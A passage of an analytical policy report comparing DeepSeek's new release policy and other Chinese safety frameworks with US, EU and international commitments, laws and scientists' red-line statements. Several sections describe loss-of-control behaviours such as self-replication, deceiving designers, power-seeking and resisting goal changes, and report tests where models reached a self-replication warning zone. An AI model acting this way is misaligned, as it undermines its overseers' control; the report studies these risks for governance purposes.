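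Most of the list is routine. DeepSeek (2026), the company's V3.2 model card, already gives the architecture, the context length and a total size of 671 billion parameters, under headings that resemble the EU's documentation form for general-purpose models. DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025 and dated the card 17 April 2026. A gap of four and a half months would breach the new policy, and anyone could prove the breach by comparing the release date with the date on the card.

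The last item on the list matters most. It passes all four tests because DeepSeek has to publish the statement with each release, and any reader can see whether it has. Checking whether the statement is true is harder, but because the weights are open, an outside laboratory can download the model and repeat the evaluations without DeepSeek's permission.

The listed items do not include the tier or the size of the safety margin. A reader may therefore learn that DeepSeek found a release acceptable without learning which conditions the company thought it had to meet. Outsiders could estimate the tier by running the same benchmarks on the new model and its rivals, but they could not reconstruct the margin because it rests on expert judgement.

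### The ethics committee

Yicai Global reports that DeepSeek's AI ethics committee must have at least seven members, with a chair and two vice-chairs. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. DeepSeek also keeps the people who evaluate a model separate from those who release it.

The separation is useful because a team with a launch date to meet is badly placed to judge whether a worrying test result is a fluke. It protects the release decision less well than the evaluation. DeepSeek is not known to have published the committee's voting rule. If each of the seven groups has one vote and a simple majority decides, then management, the model team, product and operations, which all have a stake in the launch, could approve a release over the objections of safety, legal and policy. DeepSeek could remove this problem by requiring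 the safety team's consent.

Chinese law probably explains why DeepSeek's committee has seven members. The government's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require organisations whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive matters to set up an ethics committee and register it on a national platform. The committee must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. DeepSeek's committee has the minimum size and nearly the same name, so it may well also be the one the measures require. But DeepSeek brings in outside experts only when necessary. If those experts are not members, the committee as described would lack the outside membership that the measures require, which is the requirement that matters most for independence.

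### What the US developers promise

METR lists model weight security and deployment limits among the common elements of twelve companies' policies. Some developers word these elements much more firmly than others. The table compares DeepSeek with three of the twelve. Its entries on outside assessment include arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have made separately from their frameworks.

| Matter | DeepSeek | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
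|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halting development or release | Will not release if the risk is unacceptable | No promise to pause regardless of rivals since February 2026 | Adds safeguards before releasing a "High" model; halts development of a "Critical" one until it has defined adequate safeguards | Releases a model above a threshold only after an internal body accepts the argument that it is safe |
| Protecting weights | General promise | Describes its protections and publishes goals for improving them | Security controls linked to its thresholds | Recommended security levels for each threshold |
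| Outside assessment | No known promise | METR staff with access like that of employees | Four embedded assessors | At the company's discretion |
| Disclosure | Statement in each model card | Regular risk reports | Results with major releases | Results with major releases |
| Internal oversight | Committee must approve | A responsible officer, the chief executive and the board | Advisory group recommends, management decides, a board committee oversees | Internal safety councils |

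On paper, DeepSeek's committee has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because DeepSeek's management needs the committee's approval to publish the weights, while OpenAI's management can overrule the group's recommendations. The difference may be small in practice, since DeepSeek's management has seats on the committee.

OpenAI's promise to halt is the firmest in the table, but the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition therefore affects OpenAI's promises as well as DeepSeek's.

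In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to do so unilaterally, arguing that a careful developer that stops alone leaves the frontier to less careful ones. The argument has some force, because one company's pause does not prevent another company's model from causing a catastrophe. But the decision also shows that a firmly worded promise offers little assurance once it becomes hard to keep. The old commitment specified who would act, when and how, and Anthropic removed it by publishing a new version of the document.

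刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for safety work, nine months after it gave up the commitment. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it had paused training an internal model to meet its safety standards. Companies can evidently delay or pause training without a promise that forces them to. But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company wants, and outsiders have no standard for judging when it should end.

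Outside assessment, by contrast, has become firmer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six members of METR's staff had access like that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

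These arrangements let somebody outside the company see whether it acted, which most safety promises do not. Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model through an API. An outside assessor admitted to the company could also read the record of a safety margin and ask the engineers what they left out. The company still decides whom to admit, and it could decline to renew an agreement it found uncomfortable.

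### The pledges of 2024

Several Chinese developers had made joint promises before any of the Chinese frontier frameworks appeared. Z.AI, then called Zhipu, was among the first 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights and to explain how outsiders take part in their assessments. Each company was to publish its own framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

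The promise to halt means nothing until a company has set a threshold. The other promises therefore depend on the duty to publish, which is also the easiest to check. Zhipu is not on METR's list of companies with published policies, and the open-weight framework it later helped write is only guidance.

In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China, a body with close ties to a government research institute, published a domestic set of safety commitments. The 17 initial signatories included DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research on frontier safety.

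These commitments name the parties, but they describe the actions broadly and set no conditions that trigger them. A company that runs adversarial tests for one afternoon a year has arguably tested its models. The main difference from the Seoul text is that no test result obliges the company to hold a model back.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw the Paris summit as a chance for US and Chinese companies to agree on safety measures. The Chinese and Western promises did cover the same subjects. But DeepSeek then took almost two years to publish a policy with conditions for release, so the overlap was a poor guide to how soon specific rules would follow.

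### What Chinese rules require

Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework carries more political weight than the companies' pledges because the national internet regulator backs it, but it creates no legal duty of its own. Chinese authorities can later make parts of such a document binding by writing them into a mandatory standard or a regulation, so companies have some reason to follow it early.

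The ethics-review measures are binding on universities, research institutes and companies whose work raises ethical risks. They require a further review by outside experts for a list of project types, including algorithms able to mobilise the public or steer opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems in settings that affect safety or health. Persuasive models could plausibly fall under this list, but it does not specifically mention skill at hacking or at correcting laboratory procedures. The measures set no fines of their own and refer to other laws for penalties. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other government bodies consulted on ethics rules specific to AI.

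China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have more effect on daily business. A company whose public service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service. The tests behind these assessments deal mainly with political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights, so a model could pass them all and still be very good at writing code for cyberattacks. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt internal development, so they apply much more clearly to a chatbot than to model weights posted on a foreign platform.

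A law on frontier risks could change this, but none is known to be close. The cabinet's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law, but the 2025 plan left it out. Carnegie Endowment (2025) nevertheless reports that after DeepSeek's success early that year, Chinese leaders promised to create and improve AI laws. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to improving AI risk monitoring and strengthening ethical norms, but it sets no limits that models must stay within.

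The state has more leverage than this list of rules suggests. A regulator that controls access to the domestic market can summon a company's managers and expect them to listen, whatever the fine in the statute. That pressure could make DeepSeek keep a promise, but it could as easily make the company release a model that the government wants widely used, and outsiders would rarely learn about it in either case.

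### What the EU requires

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance by other means. The first signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no Chinese developer.

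The Code covers all five matters:

- Halting: a signatory goes ahead with development and release only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin.
- Weights: it sets a security goal and protects unreleased weights against the attackers it has identified.
- Outside assessment: it brings in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find qualified people.
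- Disclosure: it gives its framework and a report on each model to the European regulator, and publishes summaries where these are needed to reduce risk.
- Internal oversight: it allocates responsibility for systemic risk at every level, including the board, and provides the staff and money.

It also gives signatories two days to report a model's involvement in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, and ten days for a death. DeepSeek has promised to take complaints through a published contact channel but is not known to have set a deadline for telling anyone else.

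METR notes that the Code requires a state-of-the-art framework, meaning one that "goes beyond best practice". On most of these points, a company cannot satisfy the Code just by writing down what it already does. But the company still largely chooses its own limit on acceptable risk, as DeepSeek does.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Nobody in law | None |
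| AI Industry Alliance of China commitments, 2024 | Nobody in law | None |
| TC260 framework 3.0, 2026 | Nobody in law | None |
| Chinese ethics-review measures, 2023 | Organisations in China doing ethically sensitive research | As other laws provide |
| Chinese generative AI measures, 2023 | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Warning, order to correct, suspension, and penalties under other laws |
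| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | The largest frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |

The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, although this would not recall published weights. DeepSeek owes these duties only for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate other models. It may struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with little staff or property in Europe, but European business customers would probably hesitate to build on a banned model.

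California's law instead requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that breaks its own published rule thus breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can sue. METR's later template marks which of its clauses derive from this law. A similar rule in China would make DeepSeek's policy enforceable without the government having to set its own limit on hacking ability.

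### Is a promise without a sanction worth anything?

刘 doubts that companies will keep their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. A company loses no revenue by promising to withhold dangerous models while none of its models is dangerous enough to withhold. Once it has a very capable model and customers waiting for it, keeping the promise could mean giving up a lot of revenue, and this is also when the public needs the company to keep it. If breaking the promise brings no penalty, a company that cares only about profit will break it.

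The usual reply is that publication brings penalties of another sort. Customers can leave, engineers can resign, and journalists can put the promise next to the release. Both sides of the argument fit into one inequality. A company that cares only about money keeps a promise if

chance of discovery × loss if discovered > gain from breaking it

Suppose a company would earn 200 million yuan by releasing a model in breach of a promise, and would lose 500 million in business if the breach were discovered. If the promise is vague and the chance of discovery is 20%, the expected loss is 100 million, so the company breaks the promise. If the promise is specific and outsiders can run the test themselves, the chance might rise to 60%. The expected loss is then 300 million, so the company keeps the promise, although no law requires it to.

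A fine alone may do little when a broken promise is unlikely to be discovered. If the only evidence is an internal record, the chance of discovery might be 10%. Adding a fine of one billion yuan would raise the loss on discovery to 1.5 billion yuan and the expected loss to 150 million, which is still less than the gain. DeepSeek's promise about safety margins resembles this case, while its promise about model cards resembles the one with a 60% chance of discovery. Letting an outside assessor read the record of the safety margin would probably do more than a fine to make DeepSeek keep that promise.

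The reply has weaknesses. The loss of 500 million yuan depends on customers caring, and a business that chose a model because it was free may not. Nobody can check a promise without its text, and DeepSeek's summary did not stay on its website. A company can also change a promise before it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did, though publication made that change visible. In November 2026, The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported on a public statement whose organisers still held the February decision against the company, but the criticism did not restore the commitment.

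Penalties for breaking promises also give companies a reason to promise less. Under a law like California's, the legally safest framework is one full of "may", "consider" and "where appropriate". The EU limits this by prescribing much of what a framework must contain. DeepSeek wrote "must not" in a document that no Chinese court is likely to enforce, and it might have chosen softer wording if it could have been fined for breaking its promise.

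## Whether the language of international scientific statements reached these documents

No law required Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI or DeepSeek to write about red lines, deceptive models or AI systems that copy themselves. Since 2023, leading scientists from China and the West have issued joint statements asking developers and governments to deal with these dangers, and some of the statements' terms later appeared in the Chinese documents. The terms may have come from the statements, but several other explanations are also plausible.

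### What the scientists asked for

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings led by prominent computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada, and each ends with a joint statement. The scientists who met in Oxford in 2023 already wanted red lines. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they recommended that any system that crossed one be terminated immediately, along with all its copies.

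The meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 produced an actual list. The signatories included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award for computer science, as Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports, and Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the research institute BAAI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five demands:

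- AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help.
- No AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
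- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within these limits. They also called on governments to register the largest models and training runs, and on developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the developer 01.AI.

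IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the September 2024 meeting in Venice, introduces early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold needs only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it has to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe. The signatories wanted states to require audits by outsiders with access to a developer's staff, systems and records. They also wanted research into methods that would let states check developers' claims, and eventually each other's. Lu Chaochao, a research scientist at Shanghai AI Lab, signed the statement, according to the participant list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

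Participants in the Shanghai meeting, held from 22 to 25 July 2025, called for safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines for AI behaviour, and investment in systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI lists Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo and research scientists from Shanghai AI Lab among the signatories. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed. The signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control, whereas earlier statements had treated the dangers as largely in the future.

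Three other international texts mainly assess evidence or set research priorities. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities appeared in 2025 and again in July 2026. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drew on more than 100 experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026. Tse and colleagues cite the panel's argument that shared, standardised risk thresholds are urgently needed.

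### Which demands appear in the Chinese documents

The table shows whether six demands from the Beijing and Venice statements appear in the Chinese documents. "Weakened" means that a document covers the subject but calls for less than the statement does.

| Demand | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2.0 | Concordia AI and Z.AI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines | Same wording, for outcomes instead of abilities | Same wording, taken from 2.0 | Same wording, with reference to 2.0 |
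| No autonomous replication or improvement | Weakened: a warning sign | Weakened: covered only through the lines in 2.0 | Weakened: DeepSeek tests for it but does not rule it out |
| No substantial help with weapons of mass destruction | Weakened: the red line is an attack | Weakened: the same red line, with tougher tests | Weakened: DeepSeek compares the model with others |
| No consistent deception of designers or regulators | Weakened: a warning sign | Weakened: developers disclose how they monitor a model's reasoning | Weakened: one of several behaviours under loss of control |
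| Early-warning thresholds | Same idea, in nearly the same words | Same idea, in nearly the same words | Weakened: the trigger depends on rival models |
| Independent verification | Weakened: advice that nobody has to follow | Weakened: advice to have the most capable releases audited | Absent as a promise |

The Chinese framework keeps the term "red line" but largely changes its meaning. Most of the Beijing red lines are limits on what an AI system may be able to do, while the framework's red lines are disasters that must not happen. The framework moves abilities such as self-replication and deception down to its yellow line, where a developer can still release the model with added safeguards.

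In Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 tests, some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication, which under the Chinese framework meant they needed stronger safeguards and a controlled deployment. But if those models could copy themselves without human approval, they had crossed a red line as the Beijing signatories defined it.

A limit on an ability is easier to test than a limit on an outcome, but it could also stop a model that has no tendency to use the ability.

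The demands that would require the most money or the greatest loss of independence appear least in the Chinese documents. None of these documents is known to adopt the one-third budget share. DeepSeek records the safety margin for a top-tier model internally, whereas the Venice signatories wanted outside auditors to see such records.

### The argument from shared language

The case for influence has three premises:

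1. Chinese scientists endorsed a demand in an international statement.
2. A later Chinese document contains that demand.
3. The endorsement is the likeliest explanation for its presence there.

The first premise is true of individuals. Lu's signature shows what one researcher at Shanghai AI Lab supported, but it did not commit the laboratory. The second premise is true of the vocabulary and the idea of an early warning, but only a weaker version of it is true of most of the specific limits. The argument depends most on the third premise, which is also the hardest to establish.

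Tse and colleagues date Shanghai AI Lab's first test report to 22 July 2025, the day the Shanghai dialogue opened. That report already applied the red and yellow lines, so the lines cannot have come from the Shanghai statement or from the UN panel's report, which came out a year later.

The Venice statement's influence on the yellow line is harder to judge. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, proposed yellow and red lines at the World AI Conference in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting, so the basic idea did not come from the statement. Lu could even have brought it to Venice from the laboratory.

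The details may instead have come from the international statements. *Towards AI-45° Law*, which Lu co-wrote and the laboratory published in December 2024, requires basic testing for models below the yellow line and more rigorous assurance above it. The Venice signatories had made the same division three months earlier. The Beijing list also came out four months before Zhou's speech, so it could have influenced his choice of the term "red line".

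### The same people on both sides

Lu signed the Venice statement and co-wrote the laboratory's 2026 test report with Liu and colleagues. Tse signed the Shanghai statement and is the first named contributor to the open-weight framework his organisation wrote with Z.AI. For these two, a simpler explanation than influence is that each expressed the same view in both documents.

Tse was already calling for international red lines at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where he spoke of an "urgent need to broker consensus" on them, according to a Concordia AI transcript. He would probably have put red lines into a framework whether or not he later signed anything in Shanghai. However, he spoke in Seoul two months after the Beijing statement, so the speech does not show what he would have proposed without that statement.

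Shared authorship weakens the claim that a statement persuaded the writers of the guidance, but the meetings may still have mattered. People who already agree that a danger is serious can describe it in incompatible ways. A few days of joint drafting gives them a common list of dangers and common terms for them, and some assurance that colleagues abroad will recognise both. If this happened, the dialogues shaped the wording and perhaps the writers' confidence in using it. The published texts can't show whether it did, but the drafts and correspondence could.

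### Wording from the United States and Europe

The US frameworks are a possible common source. The Venice signatories wrote that their early-warning approach built on existing voluntary commitments such as "responsible scaling policies", the name Anthropic had given its framework in 2023. The Chinese framework could have drawn on the same policies directly. A similarity between the Venice statement and the yellow line would then show only that both drew on the US frameworks.

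The Chinese framework bases its red lines on outcomes, and Meta similarly calls its own approach "outcomes-led". In this respect, the framework is closer to Meta's policy than to the Beijing statement.

The evidence suggests that DeepSeek's definition of loss of control drew on the European Union's Code of Practice. According to Beijing News, the behaviours the definition includes are self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in set goals, power-seeking, and autonomously creating or improving AI models or systems.

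*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the same seven items in the same order, after an opening item on misalignment with human intentions or values. If two drafters had independently chosen these seven items and ordered them at random, the orders would match once in 5,040 times (7!). Real lists are not random, since replication and improvement naturally go together. But "self-reasoning" is an odd term that two drafters would be unlikely to choose separately. The Beijing statement includes neither that term nor resistance to changes in goals.

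METR issued an early version of its template, based on a draft of the Code, in simplified Chinese, so DeepSeek's staff could have worked from that instead of the Code itself.

The scientists may still have had some influence through the Code, because some of them helped to write it. Bengio, who took part in the Beijing dialogue and signed the Shanghai statement, chaired one of the Code's working groups. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of another, co-authored *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) with Tse. An idea could have passed from the dialogues to the Code and then to DeepSeek. Establishing that route would require evidence that the drafters took these items from the dialogues rather than from the large technical literature on the same dangers.

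### State policy and stronger models

The Chinese state had also asked for some of this. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference in July 2025, includes "technical safety guidelines for open source communities". Sixteen months later, Tse and colleagues describe their own framework as "establishing technical safety guidelines for the open source community". Their text matches the plan more closely here than it matches the IDAIS statements anywhere, which suggests that they wanted officials to see the framework as a response to a national request.

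The plan also supported the early launch of a UN scientific panel, so a Chinese organisation had both a political and a scientific reason to cite the panel's work.

State policy is a good explanation for the choice of subjects. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the 2025 framework of TC260, the Chinese standards committee, showed growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. But that framework came out in September, after version 1.0 of the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework, so it cannot have been the source of version 1.0's lines.

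State policy is not fully separate from the scientists' views either. Lin (2025) explains in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the government drafted the TC260 document with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. Experts who help write a state document may later cite it as an outside authority.

DeepSeek gives a different reason for its policy. 每日经济新闻 reports that the company cites a large jump in model capabilities and growing research suggesting that frontier models may already be able to cause systemic harm. This is a plausible explanation for the timing, because a rule about autonomous cyberattacks would have had little to restrict when models could barely write working code.

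It explains the wording much less well. A company alarmed by its own test results could have described the danger in its own terms, without the Code's list. Stronger models are also not enough to explain the policy, because other Chinese developers with highly capable models have published no framework. 程 notes that Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 came out on 25 November, eight days before the policy. DeepSeek had commissioned the assessment and may have seen results earlier, but eight days is little time to write a twelve-page policy from scratch.

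### What the citations show

Tse and colleagues cite the UN panel's report, the International AI Safety Report 2026 and the 2026 Singapore Consensus on the first page of their summary. They do not mention IDAIS in their text, although Tse had signed its Shanghai statement sixteen months earlier. The lack of a citation is therefore poor evidence that a statement had no influence. Authors may not think to cite a source for a view they already hold, and a UN report carries more weight with governments than a statement by individuals.

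The framework's citations show that it was written with knowledge of the reports and that readers were meant to connect it with them. One way to judge whether a report also changed the framework is to ask what the framework would lack if it had been written without that report.

Tse and colleagues cite the UN panel's call for shared thresholds in support of a decision they had in effect already made, so the call probably changed nothing. They took their red and yellow lines from Framework 2.0, and version 1.0 had introduced such lines a year before the panel reported.

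There is stronger evidence that the International AI Safety Report 2026 influenced one recommendation. Tse and colleagues cite its warning that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and then advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed what the release threshold should be. Without the report, that advice might have been missing or weaker.

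DeepSeek's rule about recording each release's cumulative risk followed a few weeks later. This is the most promising evidence that an international scientific report influenced a Chinese company's rules, but it is only one idea, and DeepSeek could have found it elsewhere.

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in Framework 2.0. This is stronger evidence that one document influenced another, because the company needs red lines to apply its upper tiers.

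### From guidance to a company's policy

The closest match is between DeepSeek's policy and the open-weight framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published the month before. Both defend open weights with the same points in the same order.

| Tse and colleagues, November 2026 | DeepSeek, 3 December 2026, in translation |
|---|---|
| Accelerate academic research | Accelerate academic research |
| Drive widespread economic innovation | Drive economic innovation |
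| Increase transparency | Increase transparency by letting outsiders inspect and verify a model's behaviour |
| Allow data to remain under local governance | Keep data under local governance when a model runs locally |
| Complement closed systems with customisable defences | Complement closed systems with customisable defences |
| Reduce dependence on any single point of failure | Reduce dependence on any single point of failure |

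This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Tse and colleagues also write that the relevant question is often which release channel is appropriate, and DeepSeek describes its own decision the same way. Both prefer safeguards that keep working after release.

Even DeepSeek's tiers have a precedent in the framework. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open-weight releases that outperform the best closed models, standard protocols for those that equal them, and lighter measures for those well below them. DeepSeek drew the boundaries differently, but it also matches scrutiny to how a model compares with competing models.

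The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's drafters worked from Concordia AI's text, or that the two organisations discussed their drafts. They were already in contact over the assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. Publication dates alone don't establish who wrote the shared sentences first. Either way, there is good evidence that the guidance document and the company's policy are linked.

The claim that international statements shaped the guidance has moderate support. The dialogues probably helped establish "red lines" as the common term, and the Venice statement may have influenced how the laboratory tied the amount of testing to an early warning. There is little sign that the scientists set the limits, since the guidance asks for less than their statements do on almost every point.

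The evidence that this language reached a company's policy is weaker and almost entirely indirect. The ideas could have reached DeepSeek through Concordia AI's frameworks or the European Code, but no known passage in its policy can be traced directly to an IDAIS statement. Signatures are also a poor guide to which companies have policies. StepFun, whose co-founder signed in Shanghai, is not known to have published a framework, while DeepSeek has one but is not among the employers of signatories that Concordia AI names. Two companies are too few to prove much, but a signature was evidently not enough to produce a policy.

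Comparing the wording of these documents cannot show that a statement changed a model's release, because that would require evidence of what the company would otherwise have done with the model.

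## What Chinese developers have disclosed and withheld

A developer can adopt a framework, test a model, publish the results and change a release because of them, and it can do any one of these without the others. The US developer xAI has a framework, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a deployment decision. Z.AI had published no framework when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. A company that tests a model carefully and fixes what it finds, but publishes nothing, looks the same to outsiders as one that ran no tests.

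### 857 models and 31 published results

In October 2026, the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

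The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some statement about safety, but no result that SemiAnalysis could tie to a specific model. A company that writes "we test all our models for misuse" has disclosed that it tests them, but not how any particular model performed.

The total includes many minor releases. The nine companies average 95 models each, or about one every three weeks for nearly six years, which is more often than any company builds a new flagship model. Developers commonly publish a model in several sizes, along with versions for tasks such as coding or reading images. If a company tests only the largest of eight sizes and publishes the result, the other seven may still count as releases without a published result. The period also begins two years before the first frontier frameworks, when few models anywhere could do much harm.

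If only one release in ten was a flagship, there would be about 86 flagship models, or nine or ten per company. If all 31 published results were for flagships, 36% of flagships would have a result, compared with 3.6% of all releases. Even on these generous assumptions, only about 10% of flagships would have had a result by launch. Late publication is a particular problem for open-weight models, because people may download a dangerous model before its results are published.

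SemiAnalysis could not see unpublished tests, and there must be some, at least the security assessments that Chinese rules require for many public AI services. Companies can also have their models tested by CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to companies to register for tests in June and July, after which the institute would issue certificates and publicise results. A count of companies' own disclosures could miss these tests. The 3.6% therefore measures disclosure, and the share of models that have been tested is certainly higher.

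No comparable count of Western releases appears to exist. Google, Meta and Microsoft also publish many small models, and a count that included them might produce a low percentage too. The SemiAnalysis figure is good evidence that Chinese developers publish few safety results, but it does not show how far they lag behind Western developers.

### Grades from an outside panel

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to a comparison. It grades nine companies on their current flagship models, which avoids the problem of minor releases. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, reviewed the evidence and graded each company, and the institute averaged their scores. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for the three domains most relevant to testing and disclosure.

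| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.AI | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies all failed on risk assessment, which covers the tests that companies ran and the outside reviews they allowed. Overall, however, DeepSeek scored higher than France's Mistral, and Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than xAI, even though xAI has a published framework and they do not. Part of their lead over xAI came from the current harms domain, where both received a C- and xAI received an F.

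All these grades predate the late-2026 documents. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the staged release of GLM-5.3, Moonshot AI's changes to Kimi and the framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI. DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December 2026, so its F for safety frameworks is the grade most clearly out of date. The panel had advised all three Chinese companies to publish a full framework, and DeepSeek has now partly done so.

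The grades also depend on how much a company tells the institute. Z.AI answered the institute's survey, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. DeepSeek fell from a D to an F between the winter and summer editions, and Z.AI fell from a D to a D-. The reviewers wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". That was a fair description in June, but within six months three Chinese developers had limited what they released and had either cited the danger of hacking as a reason or described it in detail.

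### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments.

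Z.AI writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the last phase of training. ExploitGym is a set of 869 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.3 completed 130 of them when it had six hours for each. GLM-5.2 had completed 39. Axios reports that Z.AI had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the company must have been surprised only by the speed of improvement.

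The card gives scores for GLM-5.3's capabilities but none for how often it refuses to help an attacker. It also contains no threshold for delaying a release. Z.AI evidently decided that the results called for caution, which is a reasonable reaction to a surprise, but nobody outside the company could have predicted that decision. Outsiders also can't tell whether Z.AI would wait two weeks, two months or not at all before releasing a successor that completes 200 tasks.

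*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher as saying that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying the release of model weights. Concordia AI later wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai, so it isn't fully independent, but the claim is specific enough that a single earlier case would refute it.

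The delay itself was not unusual, since a gap of one or two weeks between launching a service and releasing the weights is ordinary business. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports, without mentioning safety, that Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July. Z.AI had also offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers before it published the weights, according to Dataconomy. Z.AI's decision to begin with vetted security partners was new. A company that only wanted a head start on sales would have opened the service to every customer at once.

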